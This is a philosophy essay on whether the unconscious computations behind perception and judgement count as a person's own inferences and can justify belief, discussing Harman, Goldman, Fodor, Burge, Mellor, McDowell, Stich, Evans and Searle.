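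Harman described induction as a change in a person's beliefs that makes them explain one another as well as possible while altering them as little as possible. On this view, reasoning can mean giving up old beliefs as well as adding new ones. Suppose someone believes that it rained overnight and that if it rained, the pavement is wet, but then sees a dry pavement. She can use logic to work out that these claims conflict, but which one she should give up depends on her other beliefs, for example about who told her of the rain and whether the pavement is under a roof. Harman (2011) later wrote in *Notes on Practical Reasoning* that rules of logic are about what implies what, not about what anyone should believe.

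This makes hidden reasoning more plausible, since nobody could consciously review everything she believes before deciding about a pavement. But it also makes the principle about false steps harder to apply. Nearly everyone's total view contains some falsehood. If the conclusion of an inference is a whole view, the principle could rule out all knowledge gained by reasoning, unless we can say which parts of the view a particular belief essentially depends on.

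### The candle and the mirrors

Gettier cases also occur in perception, and Harman used them to argue that seeing involves inference. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes one that Marshall Swain suggested. A man in a dark room believes that a candle is ahead of him. There is one several yards ahead, but he sees it only through a system of mirrors that he doesn't know about, which makes it look as if he were seeing it directly. His belief is true, but he does not know that the candle is ahead of him.

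If all perceptual belief rests on inference, as Harman held, the familiar explanation is that the man infers where the candle is from the false premise that he sees whatever he sees directly. On this account, he must have relied on the premise unconsciously, since he never consciously considered it. Harman gave a similar case early in *Thought*. As Goldman notes, the viewer there doesn't see the candle at all, which could happen if a mirror hid one candle and reflected another.

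Later in the book, in the chapter "Inference in Perception", Harman gave a different reason for describing perception as inference. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, quotes the main steps of his argument. People judge how far away things are by cues such as overlapping surfaces and changes in texture, and these cues make their judgements reasonable. Psychologists treat the perceiver as an information-processing mechanism, a kind of computer. Harman argued that since it is natural to say that computers infer, it is natural to say the same of perceivers.

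Traditional philosophers who believed in perceptual inference usually took it to start from how things look. Harman traced it back to the stimulation of the sense organs, because cues have already helped determine whether something looks near or far. He held that the stimulations themselves are the perceiver's data, though he denied that an ordinary perceiver has beliefs *about* the retina. He gave this reason for saying that the perceiver believes the data: "He uses them in the way one uses beliefs in inference."

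The mug example left open what could make the viewer's attitude to the disparity between her retinal images *hers*. Harman would answer that she uses it as she uses her beliefs. But it is hard to rely on this answer without circularity. The disparity counts as something she believes because the process that uses it is an inference, and whether that process is an inference or merely a computation depends on whether its starting points are states like beliefs.

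Stich objects that the important question is whether perceptual processing resembles ordinary inference in important ways, not whether "inference" is a natural word to use about computers. He thinks only empirical work can settle this, and that it might well find such a resemblance. He also presses Harman on what a perceiver believes when she believes her retinal stimulations. Harman replies that the stimulations represent things in a way that may be impossible to put into words, which Stich calls a retreat into mysticism.

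The candle example does not help with this problem. If the argument from false steps works, it shows that the man assumed he was seeing directly. It shows nothing about texture or disparity, and the stimulation of his retina isn't a conclusion that could have been false. Someone could accept that people make unconscious assumptions about how they are seeing and still deny that they infer anything from the state of their retinas.

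### Goldman's explanation without inference

By 1976 Goldman had given up the requirement of a causal connection to the fact. He now explained perceptual knowledge as an ability to tell situations apart. Leaving out technicalities, his account says that someone perceptually knows, without inference, that an object has some property if:

1. the object has the property;
2. her perceptual experience of the object causes her to believe this without inference; and
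3. there is no *relevant* alternative situation in which an object lacked the property but gave her an experience that was the same in every respect that matters to her belief, and so led her to the same belief.

His best-known example is Henry, who is driving through the country and correctly identifies a barn. Ordinarily he would know that it was a barn. But he doesn't realize that the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. If he had been looking at a facade, he would have taken it for a barn, and this possibility is relevant because there are so many facades around. So he doesn't know that what he sees is a barn.

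The alternative also has to produce a similar experience. Oscar sees a dachshund and believes it is a dog. He tends to mistake wolves for dogs, and there are wolves nearby. But a wolf would look nothing like the dachshund, so this tendency doesn't stop him from knowing that the dachshund is a dog.

Goldman explains the candle case the same way. The candle could have been behind the man, with the mirrors making it appear in front of him. Normally nobody would take this possibility seriously, but the mirrors in the room make it relevant, and the man could not tell it apart from his actual situation. Goldman says his explanation makes "no unnecessary appeal to inference". He grants that expectations influence what people perceive, but does not think it is obvious that this influence is inference.

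Harman cannot easily dismiss Goldman's explanation as a mere alternative, because his own case for hidden inference is an inference to the best explanation. He takes the man's lack of knowledge as evidence and explains it by an unconscious premise. By his own theory, he may accept that explanation only if it is better than its competitors, and Goldman's explains the same evidence without positing an extra mental event.

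Goldman admits that his account has gaps. He does not say which alternatives are relevant, and thinks that perhaps no rule settles this. He also describes a man who, after a blow to the head, begins to recognise one of two twins by a mole she happens to have developed that day. Goldman doubts that this is knowledge, so he adds the rather vague requirement that a tendency to form a belief must have arisen in an appropriate way. He set out to explain only perceptual knowledge that involves no inference, so he offers no replacement for Harman's treatment of Mary and the Ford.

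Harman and Goldman also disagree more deeply about what knowledge is. Goldman observes that people naturally say a door with an electric eye "knows" they are coming, but find it odd to say that it has good reasons for thinking so. He takes this to suggest that knowledge depends more on telling things apart than on having reasons. If he is right, a judgement that someone knows or fails to know needn't be evidence about reasoning.

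### Adding and removing steps

A critic could also object that Harman's method lets him posit an inference wherever he needs one. His discussion of evidence that a person doesn't have gives this objection some force. In one of his examples, Donald tells you that he is going to Italy for the summer, and you see him off at the airport. A month later, you would ordinarily know that he was in Italy. But Donald has written letters saying that he is in San Francisco and has had someone mail them to you from there. Two of them are in your unopened mail. Harman judges that you no longer know where Donald is, even though he is in Italy and your reasons for thinking so have nothing to do with the letters. He thinks you would know if Donald had written the letters but never sent them.

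You don't seem to have inferred anything false about your mail. Harman therefore proposes that you may infer something only if you also infer that there is no undermining evidence you don't possess. When the letters are in the pile, this extra conclusion is false, and the original principle explains why you lack knowledge. But he cannot say in general which evidence is undermining except by checking whether it takes away knowledge. To avoid an endless series of prior inferences, he also has to make the extra conclusion refer to itself, so that you infer both that Donald is in Italy and that there is no undermining evidence against this whole conclusion.

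Besides citing the verdicts, Harman defends the proposal by pointing out that good scientists don't accept a conclusion until they have some reason to think that no undiscovered evidence would overturn it. This supports a standard for careful inquiry, but it is weaker evidence that everyone who believes a friend is in Italy has drawn a self-referential conclusion about missing evidence.

The method can also adjust in the other direction. A man believes that barometers fall before rain because gravity increases, pulling down first the mercury and then the rain. He sees the barometer fall and concludes that it will rain. Harman judges that the man can know this despite his false theory. Harman explains that the man makes a second inference, from the weaker but true generalisation that falling barometers normally go with rain, and that this inference gives him knowledge.

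That is plausible about barometers. But suppose someone bolts the mirrors in place so that they can only show what is straight ahead. Some people may feel that the man now knows where the candle is. His supposed premise, that he sees it directly, is still false, but Harman could credit him with a weaker premise, perhaps that things are usually where they appear to be. Harman can look for a false step in someone's reasoning when people judge that he lacks knowledge, and for a second line of reasoning without a false step when they judge that he has it.

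Goldman has similar freedom in deciding which alternatives are relevant. But he adjusts the possibilities by which we judge the man, whereas Harman adjusts his account of what took place in the man's mind, which the method was supposed to discover.

Harman's method has some value, since it gave him a reason to reject the 99% rule, and the same few assumptions cover the Ford, match and coin cases. It works best when we already have reason to think that someone made an inference and want to know which steps it had. For perception, the verdict about knowledge has to establish that there was an inference at all, and it seems too weak for that.

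### Arguing with others and reasoning alone

Nearly forty years later, Harman took a different approach to unconscious reasoning, distinguishing external from internal reasoning. In external reasoning, people argue, negotiate or justify themselves to one another, as the mug's viewer did when she cited the book to her friend. In internal reasoning, a person works something out for herself, typically changing her beliefs or intentions. External reasoning consists of words in an order, but internal reasoning need not, and Harman thinks it almost certainly involves many adjustments at once.

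Harman then questions whether anyone is ever conscious of internal reasoning, rather than only some of its intermediate and final results. He quotes the psychologist Karl Lashley's remark that "No activity of mind is ever conscious." Psychologists who study deduction have long disagreed about whether people apply logical rules or build mental models of the situation described. If people could observe themselves reasoning, it would be odd to need experiments to settle such a basic dispute.

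Harman argues that someone who has just worked through a proof in her head may have been conscious of an imagined argument, expressed in words, but not of the process that led her from each line to the next. She will probably disagree, but the claim seems hard to refute. She can report that a line occurred to her and that it follows from the one before, but usually not how her mind produced it.

If Harman is right, the viewer's unawareness of her visual system's computations doesn't show that they aren't her inferences, because she would be just as unaware of the process in her most deliberate reasoning. The two cases still differ in that she can usually state her premises after a proof but can't state the disparity in the mug example.

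### Verdicts in simulated trials

Harman cites experiments on a kind of reasoning in which people can state their starting beliefs and their conclusions but apparently observe little of the process in between. The experiments test a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard that represents a juror's beliefs as connected nodes. Claims that fit together strengthen each other, claims that conflict weaken each other, and the network adjusts until it is stable.

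A much simpler network shows how this can work. Suppose a juror considers two claims: that witnesses of a certain kind are reliable, and that the defendant is guilty. Each claim has a score from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Because the claims support each other, each gains half of the other's score in every round. If reliability starts at 0.1 and guilt at 0, both scores reach 1 after eight rounds. If reliability starts at −0.1 instead, both reach −1. This small initial difference leads to opposite verdicts, each held with complete confidence, and also changes what the juror thinks about witnesses of that kind.

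Dan Simon published an account of the experiments in 2004. As Harman describes them, the experimenters first asked people for their opinions on general matters, such as how far to trust a certain kind of eyewitness identification, or whether posting a message on a computer bulletin board is more like writing in a newspaper or talking on the telephone. The participants next read about a difficult case in which these matters were important. The experimenters then recorded their verdicts, their confidence in them and, again, their opinions on the general matters.

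Participants disagreed about guilt, but those on each side were very confident. Their general opinions had also shifted. The model predicts this, since a juror who decides that the witness was right would come to trust such witnesses more, and one who decides that the witness was wrong would trust them less. When the experimenters told participants to guard against such effects, for example by considering how things would have seemed if the evidence had come in a different order, the effects became smaller but did not disappear.

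These results fit Harman's account of reasoning as a change in one's whole view better than an account in which people hold their premises fixed and derive a verdict. They are less direct evidence that the reasoning is unconscious. Harman says that studies of this kind *assume* that the process is not available to consciousness, so the evidence about it has to be indirect. A participant might also have noticed herself becoming more favourable to the witness as she made up her mind.

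The experiments give a better example of a person's own unconscious inference than the mug or the candle, because the participants' opinions about witnesses and their verdicts are beliefs by any ordinary standard, and the participants state them. If one changes because of the other, then a belief has changed on the basis of other beliefs, whether or not anyone noticed how.

Harman compares the juror's change of mind to what happens when someone looks at a Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can suddenly seem to face the other way. The same kind of network can model both, so it is hard to tell reasoning from perceptual computation by the kind of process involved. Harman acknowledges that beliefs formed directly in response to perception may involve unconscious computation that is hard to distinguish from unconscious reasoning. He had called such cases inference in 1973, but in 2011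 he asks whether they are reasoning and leaves the question open. He adds that the boundary is partly a verbal matter and partly depends on which theory of reasoning is most fruitful.

Harman's remarks about desires suggest one way to draw the distinction. He counts desires and emotions as part of reasoning to the extent that people can have reasons for them and they provide reasons for other attitudes. A juror's trust in a witness meets this condition, since she can have reasons to trust him and her trust gives her a reason to convict. Her visual system also registers disparity, but although this has causes, it is hard to see how she could have a *reason* for it.

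## Where Fodor and Harman conflict

The mug's viewer seems entitled to believe that the mug is large. Her eyesight is good, the room is well lit and nobody is playing a trick on her. But the steps from disparity to distance, and from distance to size, took place where she couldn't observe them. It is unclear whether those steps help to justify her belief. Three claims bear on this, and each has some appeal:

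1. An inference justifies a belief only if it is the believer's own.
2. The computations behind perceptual belief are inferences that justify it.
3. Those computations are not the believer's own.

The three claims can't all be true. If the computations are inferences that justify her belief, and only her own inferences can justify it, then the computations must be hers, which the remaining claim denies. Any two of the claims are consistent, so giving up any one of them resolves the conflict.

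The list reconstructs a conflict that arises from comparing Harman's and Fodor's answers to different questions. Harman asked what people must do to know things, and Fodor asked what psychologists may attribute to organisms.

The first claim is appealing because it fits ordinary reasoning. Suppose two colleagues both believe that the last train has gone. One worked it out from the timetable and the other guessed. However good the first colleague's reasoning is, it doesn't justify the guesser's belief. If she told him her conclusion, he would have grounds for believing it, but those grounds would be her word rather than her reasoning.

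### What Harman and Fodor can each accept

In *Thought*, Harman held that perceptual belief rests on inference and that the cues behind it make it reasonable. He also treated a person's failure to know something as evidence about how that person reasons. So he has to count the computations as the perceiver's own. In the candle example, if the assumption that the man was seeing directly had belonged only to his visual system, his failure to know would not be evidence about how he reasons.

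Testimony casts some doubt on this. Suppose a friend uses a false premise to conclude that there is a candle in the next room, and tells you so. There happens to be one, but you don't know that there is, even though the mistake was in her reasoning. So a false step outside your own reasoning can apparently keep you from knowing something. Someone could explain in the same way why the man with the mirrors lacks knowledge, by attributing the false assumption to his visual system.

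Harman could answer that you drew a false conclusion too, namely that your friend said so because she knew. But the corresponding conclusion in perception would be about why one's visual system produces the output it does, and few perceivers have a view about that.

Fodor granted that the computations are not, in the most direct sense, the organism's. He also called perception a kind of inference to the best explanation, which resembles the second claim. That claim concerns both inference and justification, and his account of psychology needs only the part about inference. Someone might warn a second viewer that the mug is a trick prop, much smaller than it looks, and she might ignore the warning and believe her eyes. Her visual system might go through exactly the same steps as the first viewer's. A psychologist could then explain both beliefs in the same way, though only the first viewer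 is justified. Fodor can therefore leave it to others to say what justifies a perceptual belief, and keep his concession without contradiction.

The remaining disagreement is about whose computations they are, and it may be partly verbal. By Fodor's lax standard, the disparity is available to the viewer simply because it helps to cause her behaviour. Harman's remark that the perceiver "uses" her sensory data could mean little more than this. But if so, the data are hers in a sense too weak to help him, because information about disparity was just as available to the viewer who ignored the warning.

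### Warrant without reasons

Tyler Burge, a philosopher of perception and knowledge, gives up the second claim. In his terminology, a belief has *warrant* if it results in a suitable way from a competence that tends to produce true beliefs. *Entitlement* (2020) divides warrant into justification, which is warrant through reason, and entitlement, which is "warrant without reason". Entitlement is the main kind of warrant that perceptual beliefs have.

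He denies on definitional grounds that the step from perception to belief is an inference. He uses "inference" to mean a step from propositions to propositions that has the function of preserving truth. He thinks perceptual states are not propositional. They can be accurate or inaccurate, as a map can, but not true or false. The step from seeing the mug to believing that it is large has a related function, to turn an accurate perception into a true belief, and it fails if it doesn't do so.

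The view makes a substantive claim about where warrant comes from, so it does more than reserve the word "inference" for something else. Burge ties warrant to competence, and a competence can work perfectly and still produce a mistake. If the viewer's visual system is in good order but an unusual scene misleads it, her false belief is still warranted, and neither she nor the system is at fault. Burge calls this brute error. She can therefore get the size wrong without having reasoned badly or done anything else wrong.

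Burge agrees with Harman that high probability isn't enough for knowledge, but he explains this without crediting the perceiver with hidden premises. Someone who knows that nine-tenths of the balls in a bowl are red has warrant for believing that the first ball drawn will be red. If it is red, Burge says, she may still not have known that it would be. A true belief formed directly from perception, by contrast, is knowledge unless something specific goes wrong, such as strong evidence against it or a Gettier case. Burge requires only that the warrant connect directly with the truth of the belief. He does not offer a general account of Gettier cases, so his explanation of the candle would be less detailed than Harman's or Goldman's.

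Entitlement applies even to people who could never state a premise. A review of Burge's *Cognition through Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that if knowledge required sophisticated intellectual abilities, young children and higher animals would know nothing.

Robert Rupert, in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, quotes a 2010 passage in which Burge writes that perceptual states, "as distinct from transformations by which they are formed, are the individual's." On this view, seeing the mug as large is the viewer's own state, but the matching of edges is not hers. Burge therefore accepts the third claim in a qualified form.

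A version of the first claim probably survives as well. It would be odd if a competence could warrant her belief without being *her* competence. But a person can have a competence without carrying out its steps. She has good balance, for example, though she doesn't carry out the processes in her inner ear. Similarly, her ability to see could be hers even if the computations that make it possible are not.

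A properly working visual system doesn't guarantee that the beliefs it produces are warranted. Hamid Vahid objected that an adequate theory must allow for perceptual beliefs that lack warrant even though the system that produced them worked properly. Altschul and Brueckner (2014), in *Vahid, Burge, and Perceptual Entitlement*, reply with numerous examples of such beliefs that are consistent with Burge's account. Burge says that keeping a belief is defective if the believer ignores accessible information against it. So the viewer who ignores the warning about the prop can lose her entitlement, even though she needed no reasons to have it.

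### Dropping the demand for ownership

Reliabilists give up the first claim instead. They hold, roughly, that a belief is justified if the process that produced it generally yields true beliefs. If the viewer's visual system is reliable in this way, her belief is justified regardless of whether the process is an inference or whose inference it is.

This is the simplest solution, but it is hard to require only reliability. Because of the twin with the new mole, Goldman added that the tendency to form a belief must have arisen in an appropriate way. That requirement seems meant to exclude abilities a person has only by chance. If so, it brings back some of what made ownership attractive.

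Reliabilists can accept that ownership sometimes matters. In *Constructing Persons*, the philosopher Mason Westfall cites an argument by Lyons that a person's evidence can include her own beliefs but not sub-personal ones. A reliabilist could accept this and add that not all justification comes from evidence. On that view, the disparity would not be part of the viewer's evidence that the mug is large, but the process that uses the disparity could still justify her belief.

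### Mellor on how far inference reaches

Burge narrows the word "inference". D. H. Mellor, a philosopher at Cambridge, instead asked how much of the mind could consist of inference in a broad sense. *What Is Computational Psychology?* (1984), by Margaret Boden and Mellor, discusses Boden's description of computation as drawing inferences from representations. Mellor accepted the description and tried to find its limits.

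He began with a case in which he sees a rainbow and infers that it is raining. He argued that both beliefs are facts about him, not about items in his head. Things happen within him that make him believe it is raining, but none of them is his change of belief, just as the opening of a carburettor is not the acceleration of the car. He also had no beliefs about patterns of light intensity across his retinas. He might have acquired some since reading the vision scientist David Marr, who described such patterns as the starting point of seeing, but he noted that reading Marr had not improved his eyesight.

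If those early states aren't his beliefs, perhaps they are beliefs of his retinas or his optic nerves. Mellor didn't think that being unable to talk or lacking consciousness ruled this out, and he thought that churches and firms do get attitudes from those of their members. But he objected that a belief affects what someone does only in combination with a desire. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, and doesn't if she wants to get wet. A retina's response to light need not combine with anything in this way, since the response is itself the retina's output.

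Mellor thought the early states of vision might be representations even though they are nobody's attitudes. He needed to say why, because one state's dependence on another is not enough for computation. A bubble's surface area depends on its volume, but the bubble computes nothing. He proposed that a representation is something that people have made, or that has evolved, to induce attitudes. People make photographs for this purpose, and the early stages of seeing evolved for it. So if Marr is right, seeing can be a sequence of inferences that begins with representations to which the seer has no attitude.

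Mellor's view therefore comes close to combining the second and third claims. He doesn't discuss the first, but if the sequence justifies the belief at its end, then an inference need not start from the believer's own attitudes to justify a belief. He requires the process to be reliable, but he introduces reliability to help explain what the stages represent, and connecting it with justification would take a further argument. If an inference has to start from attitudes, most of Mellor's sequence isn't inference, though the step from the rainbow to the rain still qualifies.

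Mellor thought inference could not extend far beyond belief to other attitudes. Someone who believes that the tea will spill and stain the carpet can infer that it will spill. But someone who fears that it will spill and stain the carpet may fear only the stain, not the spill. The contents are the same in both cases, so a theory that mentions only contents can't explain the difference. Nor can it explain how a fear that the tea will spill turns into a belief with the same content. Mellor added that good inference preserves truth, which matters for belief because belief aims at truth. Someone who fears the stain because she fears the spill will try to prevent the stain whether or not the tea spills.

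Mellor drew the same conclusion about action, which conflicts with Fodor's model of deciding. An observer can compute from the viewer's beliefs and preferences that she will carry the mug with both hands. It doesn't follow that her action itself is the result of a computation, and the bubble's area isn't the result of one either. But Mellor's argument may prove less than he wanted, because part of deciding fits his own account of inference. Working out that two hands have a higher expected value than one yields a conclusion that can be true or false. Only the last step, from that conclusion to picking up the mug, doesn't fit. Mellor admitted that a computational theory could have different rules for beliefs and desires, but replied that it would then need some other theory to explain what makes a state a belief or a desire.

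### Reasons, persons and frogs

All these solutions assume a boundary between what a person does and what goes on in her. Hornsby and McDowell think this boundary exists and is deep. Suppose you board a bus because you think it goes to Westminster. According to Hornsby, it is no mystery what difference your thought made, since you would have boarded another bus if you had thought differently. An account of your nervous system can't explain this again at a lower level, because it can't show that boarding the bus was reasonable.

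On this view, the computations aren't the viewer's own and can't justify her belief, because justification belongs with explanation by reasons. The second claim is therefore false, and we need another account of what entitles her to her belief. McDowell's essay "The Content of Perceptual Experience", which Noe and Thompson (2002) include in *Vision and Mind*, suggests one. Dennett had compared ordinary seeing to a presentiment, like suddenly feeling that someone is looking over your shoulder. McDowell objected that this leaves out the presence of the thing seen. Someone who judges "That cat is asleep" can think of that particular cat because it is in view, and she doesn't need a hypothesis about what caused her hunch. The viewer could likewise be entitled to her belief simply because the mug is in plain sight. This account is more attractive for the mug than for the man with the mirrors,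 because the candle presumably seemed just as present to him.

McDowell also argued that the boundary doesn't depend on there being a person. Dennett had discussed the paper "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" and commended the suggestion that the eye really tells the *frog*. McDowell replied that "telling" is a metaphor for passing information between parts. For example, the visual system might pass on the information that there is a bug-like object at a certain place to the part that controls movement. He said nobody had yet explained how the frog itself learns anything, or "how the frog gets into the act".

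McDowell kept "sub-personal" in quotation marks because "person" does not literally apply to a frog, and he asked about "froggy involvement with content". A frog that catches a bug has found out where the bug was, and that seems true of the whole frog, not only of some part of it. Yet few people would say that the frog had a reason for its belief, or that we could criticise it for flicking its tongue at a pellet. So a state can apparently belong to a whole animal without being open to assessment by reasons.

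Hornsby allows a distinction between animal and sub-animal explanation, but says that it must serve a different purpose from the personal/sub-personal distinction if explanations of animal behaviour don't appeal to needs, desires, intentions and beliefs. This exposes an ambiguity in the three claims. An inference might be "the believer's own" because it belongs to the whole creature, or because the creature can answer for it with reasons. The third claim is much easier to defend in the second sense, since nobody can give a reason for her retinal disparity. A better test for the first sense would be whether a state contributes to how the creature finds its way around, but that test makes it less obvious which computations to exclude.

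### Whether there is a personal level

Rupert thinks the whole discussion rests on a mistake. In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, he argues that there is no personal level, meaning no separate layer of reality for persons and no independent vocabulary for them that is useful to science. Successful models of intelligent behaviour combine states from supposedly different levels. For example, a conscious memory and an unnoticed perceptual process might both contribute to one action, and nothing in the model would assign them to different levels.

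Rupert is scornful of arguments that rely on stressing a pronoun, such as "My visual cortex doesn't see the tree. *I* see the tree." A whole may have properties that its parts lack without belonging to another level of reality. A human body has a height, for example, while an arm has only a length. Grammar doesn't separate the levels either, since one can rephrase any statement about a part as a statement about the person. If certain cells in Joe's visual system are firing, one can say that Joe is in the state of having those cells fire. Rupert calls what we can properly attribute to a person "a nebulous affair".

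Rupert's targets include Burge, who says he knows *a priori*, without empirical investigation, that perceptual states are the individual's. Rupert replies that the best models of the data should decide whether they are. He reports finding no case in which cognitive scientists rejected an otherwise better model because it didn't fit armchair claims about a personal level. This is good evidence about how scientists choose between models, but weaker evidence about justification, since a model can predict exactly what someone will believe without showing whether she ought to believe it.

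Rupert's argument also rules out less than his conclusion suggests. He allows that beliefs and desires may appear in the best models, and he doesn't deny that mental states differ in important ways. He notes that gases differ from solids, yet nobody concludes that there is a gaseous level of nature. But the three claims require only a difference, not a difference in level. If some inferences contribute to justification in a way that others don't, philosophers can ask which ones do without believing in levels. Rupert's argument does challenge anyone who says that the computations aren't the viewer's own and whose only evidence is that "she computed the disparity" sounds odd.

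Westfall explains the boundary between personal and sub-personal states in a more conciliatory way. On his view, a psychological state is personal if everyday psychology recognises states of that kind, and sub-personal otherwise. He thinks this is the only way to unify the varied things people attribute to persons, which include pains, moods and character traits as well as beliefs. One of his examples helps with the third claim. A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below can produce the same pattern on the retina, and the visual system resolves the ambiguity by assuming that light comes from overhead. Most people also *believe* that it usually does, but their visual systems work without that belief. The same content therefore occurs both in the person's belief and in a visual assumption that isn't the person's.

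If Westfall is right, the visual system's computations are not the viewer's own, because everyday psychology does not include them. But then the first claim becomes harder to believe, because whether the viewer's belief is justified would depend on whether people ordinarily recognise the kind of inference behind it. It isn't clear why that should matter to justification.

### A definition that takes no side

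Some of these disputes may arise because people build an answer into the word "sub-personal". Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, calls a version of the distinction "thick" if it includes contested theories of the mind, as Hornsby's and McDowell's do, and proposes a "thin" version that everybody could accept. The thin version applies to statements, not to states. A statement is personal if it is transparently about a person's mental events or intentional actions, and sub-personal if it is transparently about her parts or internal organisation. "Transparently" means that what the statement is about would be obvious to anyone who fully understands it and has the relevant concepts.

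The simpler test of checking whether a statement's grammatical subject is a person doesn't work. "Paul is in such-and-such a neural state" is sub-personal even though its subject is a person. Dänzer accepts some odd results for the sake of neutrality, such as counting "Paul has a tear in his right calf muscle" as sub-personal because it is plainly about one of Paul's parts.

On this definition, "She judged that the mug was large" is a personal statement and "Her visual system computed the mug's size" is a sub-personal one. But the definition allows both to describe the same event, as some functionalists would say they do, so it doesn't imply any of the three claims. In particular, the fact that psychologists describe a computation in terms of the viewer's parts doesn't show that it isn't her own. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* likewise recommends a shared, neutral distinction, so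 that those who think explanation by reasons is autonomous and those who identify reasons with inner states can be seen as giving rival answers to the same question.

Dänzer adds that one should distrust quick arguments that the distinction is important and equally quick arguments that it isn't, citing Fodor's 1975 discussion as an example of the second kind. This criticism is a little harsh on Fodor, who advised only psychologists to ignore the distinction. But it is fair when applied to anyone who uses his argument against the first claim, which is about justification.

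## Access and integration as tests of ownership

It sounds natural to say that the viewer believes the mug is large, but odd to say that she believes anything about the disparity between her retinal images. In 1978, Stich suggested that people are responding to two features of beliefs when they make this distinction. People can normally become aware of their beliefs and report them, which he called access. Their beliefs also combine freely with one another to produce new ones, which he called inferential integration. He argued that subdoxastic states lack both. Either feature might serve as a test of whether a state is the person's own, but some states pass one test and fail the other.

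### A stored rule and a mistaken linguist

Stich's main example is grammar. Most English speakers accept "Who do you think left?" and reject "Who do you think that left?", but few can say why. Suppose a speaker's language system stores a rule, *r*, and uses it to produce these judgments. She can't report *r* and isn't conscious of it. Stich remarks that writing a grammar would be far less work if speakers were conscious of such rules.

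Suppose the speaker comes to believe that if *r* is correct, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Someone who also believed *r* would probably conclude that he is. The speaker won't, even though her language system uses *r*. A professional linguist would be in the same position with a rule she followed but hadn't yet discovered.

Stich makes a similar point about disparity, using Béla Julesz's experiments with random dots. When Julesz presented identical patterns of dots to each eye, viewers saw a flat surface. When he shifted a section of one pattern sideways, that section seemed to float in front of the rest or behind it. The viewer's visual system must register the shift, but the state that registers it leads only to beliefs about depth and perhaps a few other visible features. If she read about the shift on an instrument, her belief could lead her to almost any conclusion,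 for example that the instrument needs repair. Conversely, telling her that the dots have moved gives her a belief but doesn't put her visual system into the state that makes her see depth.

Stich's access test allows for exceptions. A paralysed person can't report her beliefs, and if psychoanalysts are right about repression, some mechanism can keep a belief out of awareness. Stich thinks people might even count *r* as a belief if psychologists found a mechanism that actively blocked access to it, but would be much more reluctant to accept beliefs that *by nature* could never become conscious.

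The tests can give different results, as in an experiment by Eckhard Hess. He showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but couldn't say why. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them, so the information seems at least close to awareness. But Stich points out that it wasn't integrated with their beliefs. If one of the men had noticed that her earlobes were also larger in the retouched photograph, he still wouldn't have concluded that several of her features were larger unless he also noticed her pupils. Stich thinks that asking about the pupils would create a new belief, whereas asking a man for his mother's maiden name brings to mind a belief he already had.

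Stich suspected that access and integration usually go together for a reason, but he didn't know what it was. Perhaps part of the reason is that once someone can put a piece of information into words, she can combine it with anything else she can put into words.

These are tests of whether a state is a belief. Applying them to ownership of an *inference* requires a further premise, that an inference must start from the thinker's own attitudes. On that premise, a process that starts from *r* or from disparity isn't her inference. Stich didn't adopt this premise. He was willing to say that subdoxastic states enter into inferences, and he gave up the principle that only beliefs do.

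### The rat and the man who believes in poison

Gareth Evans defended a similar distinction in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), which Bermúdez reprints. He wrote that a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects." A rat that has been ill after eating a certain food avoids it, and a man who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it too. The rat can show its state only by avoiding the food, but the man can also warn a friend about it or serve it to an enemy. If he thinks that small doses make people immune, he may eat a little every day. He could also have come to his belief in many different ways.

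Evans thought this flexibility depends on concepts. The man can't believe that these berries are poisonous unless he can also think that the soup, or anything else he can think about, is poisonous. He brings the same understanding of poison to all these thoughts. A speaker's tacit knowledge of grammar is more like the rat's state, since it affects only how she speaks and understands her language. She doesn't need any of the concepts a linguist would use to describe it.

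Evans didn't conclude that tacit knowledge is unreal. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 simple sentences. One theory has a separate axiom for the meaning of each sentence. Another has an axiom for each of the 20 words and one for how they combine, making 21. The theories agree about what every sentence means, but the way someone learns new words can be evidence of which theory describes her. Suppose she knows five names and five predicates, then hears a sixth name with two of those predicates in circumstances that make the meaning obvious. If she immediately understands the name with the other three, the 21-axiom theory predicts this and the 100-axiom theory doesn't explain it. There can therefore be good evidence that a single inner state underlies her grasp of the name, but in Evans's view that state still isn't a belief. Wright (1986), whose challenge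 Evans was answering, suspected that Evans's objection was decisive, though he criticised the dispositional account that Evans went on to offer.

Martin Davies's *Tacit Knowledge and Subdoxastic States* (1989) makes concepts central to the distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states. To believe something, a person must have the concepts that express what she believes, but she can be in a subdoxastic state without having the concepts a theorist uses to describe it. This requirement might be a better test than integration alone. A surgeon could rewire the viewer's brain so that disparity affected her beliefs about many subjects, such as politics and music. But if she still couldn't think about disparity, it is hard to see how she could be reasoning from it.

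Someone can have a concept without being able to explain it. Waights Hickman observes that a person can use an expression competently with no idea where to begin in explaining it. So we can require concepts without again requiring that people be able to report what they know. But requiring concepts may be too demanding in another way, because it would seem to rule out McDowell's frog, which probably has no concepts in Evans's sense.

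### Searle's connection principle

John Searle made awareness a condition for being mental at all. According to his connection principle, which he published in 1990, an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), argues for the principle in seven steps:

1. Some things only behave *as if* they had mental states. Water flowing downhill seems to look for the easiest route, but it isn't looking for anything.
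2. Unconscious beliefs and desires are not like this. A man in dreamless sleep really does believe that Denver is the capital of Colorado.
3. Real beliefs and desires represent things under some aspects and not others, which Searle calls their aspectual shape. Someone can want water without wanting H₂O.
4. Facts about behaviour or neurons, described as such, never amount to facts about aspectual shape. For example, anyone who is looking for water is also looking for H₂O.
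5. While a state is unconscious, nothing is there except neurons and what they are doing.
6. So the only sense in which an unconscious state can have an aspectual shape is that it is a possible conscious thought.
7. What exists while the state is unconscious must therefore be a feature of the brain that is able to cause such a thought.

Searle compares this with calling a substance a poison. The substance may not be harming anyone now, but its chemistry gives it the power to do harm.

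If he is right, and nobody could ever become conscious of the early stages of vision, those stages aren't attitudes of the viewer or of her visual system. In that case, her neurons did something that psychologists can describe as if it were an inference, but nobody inferred how wide the mug is.

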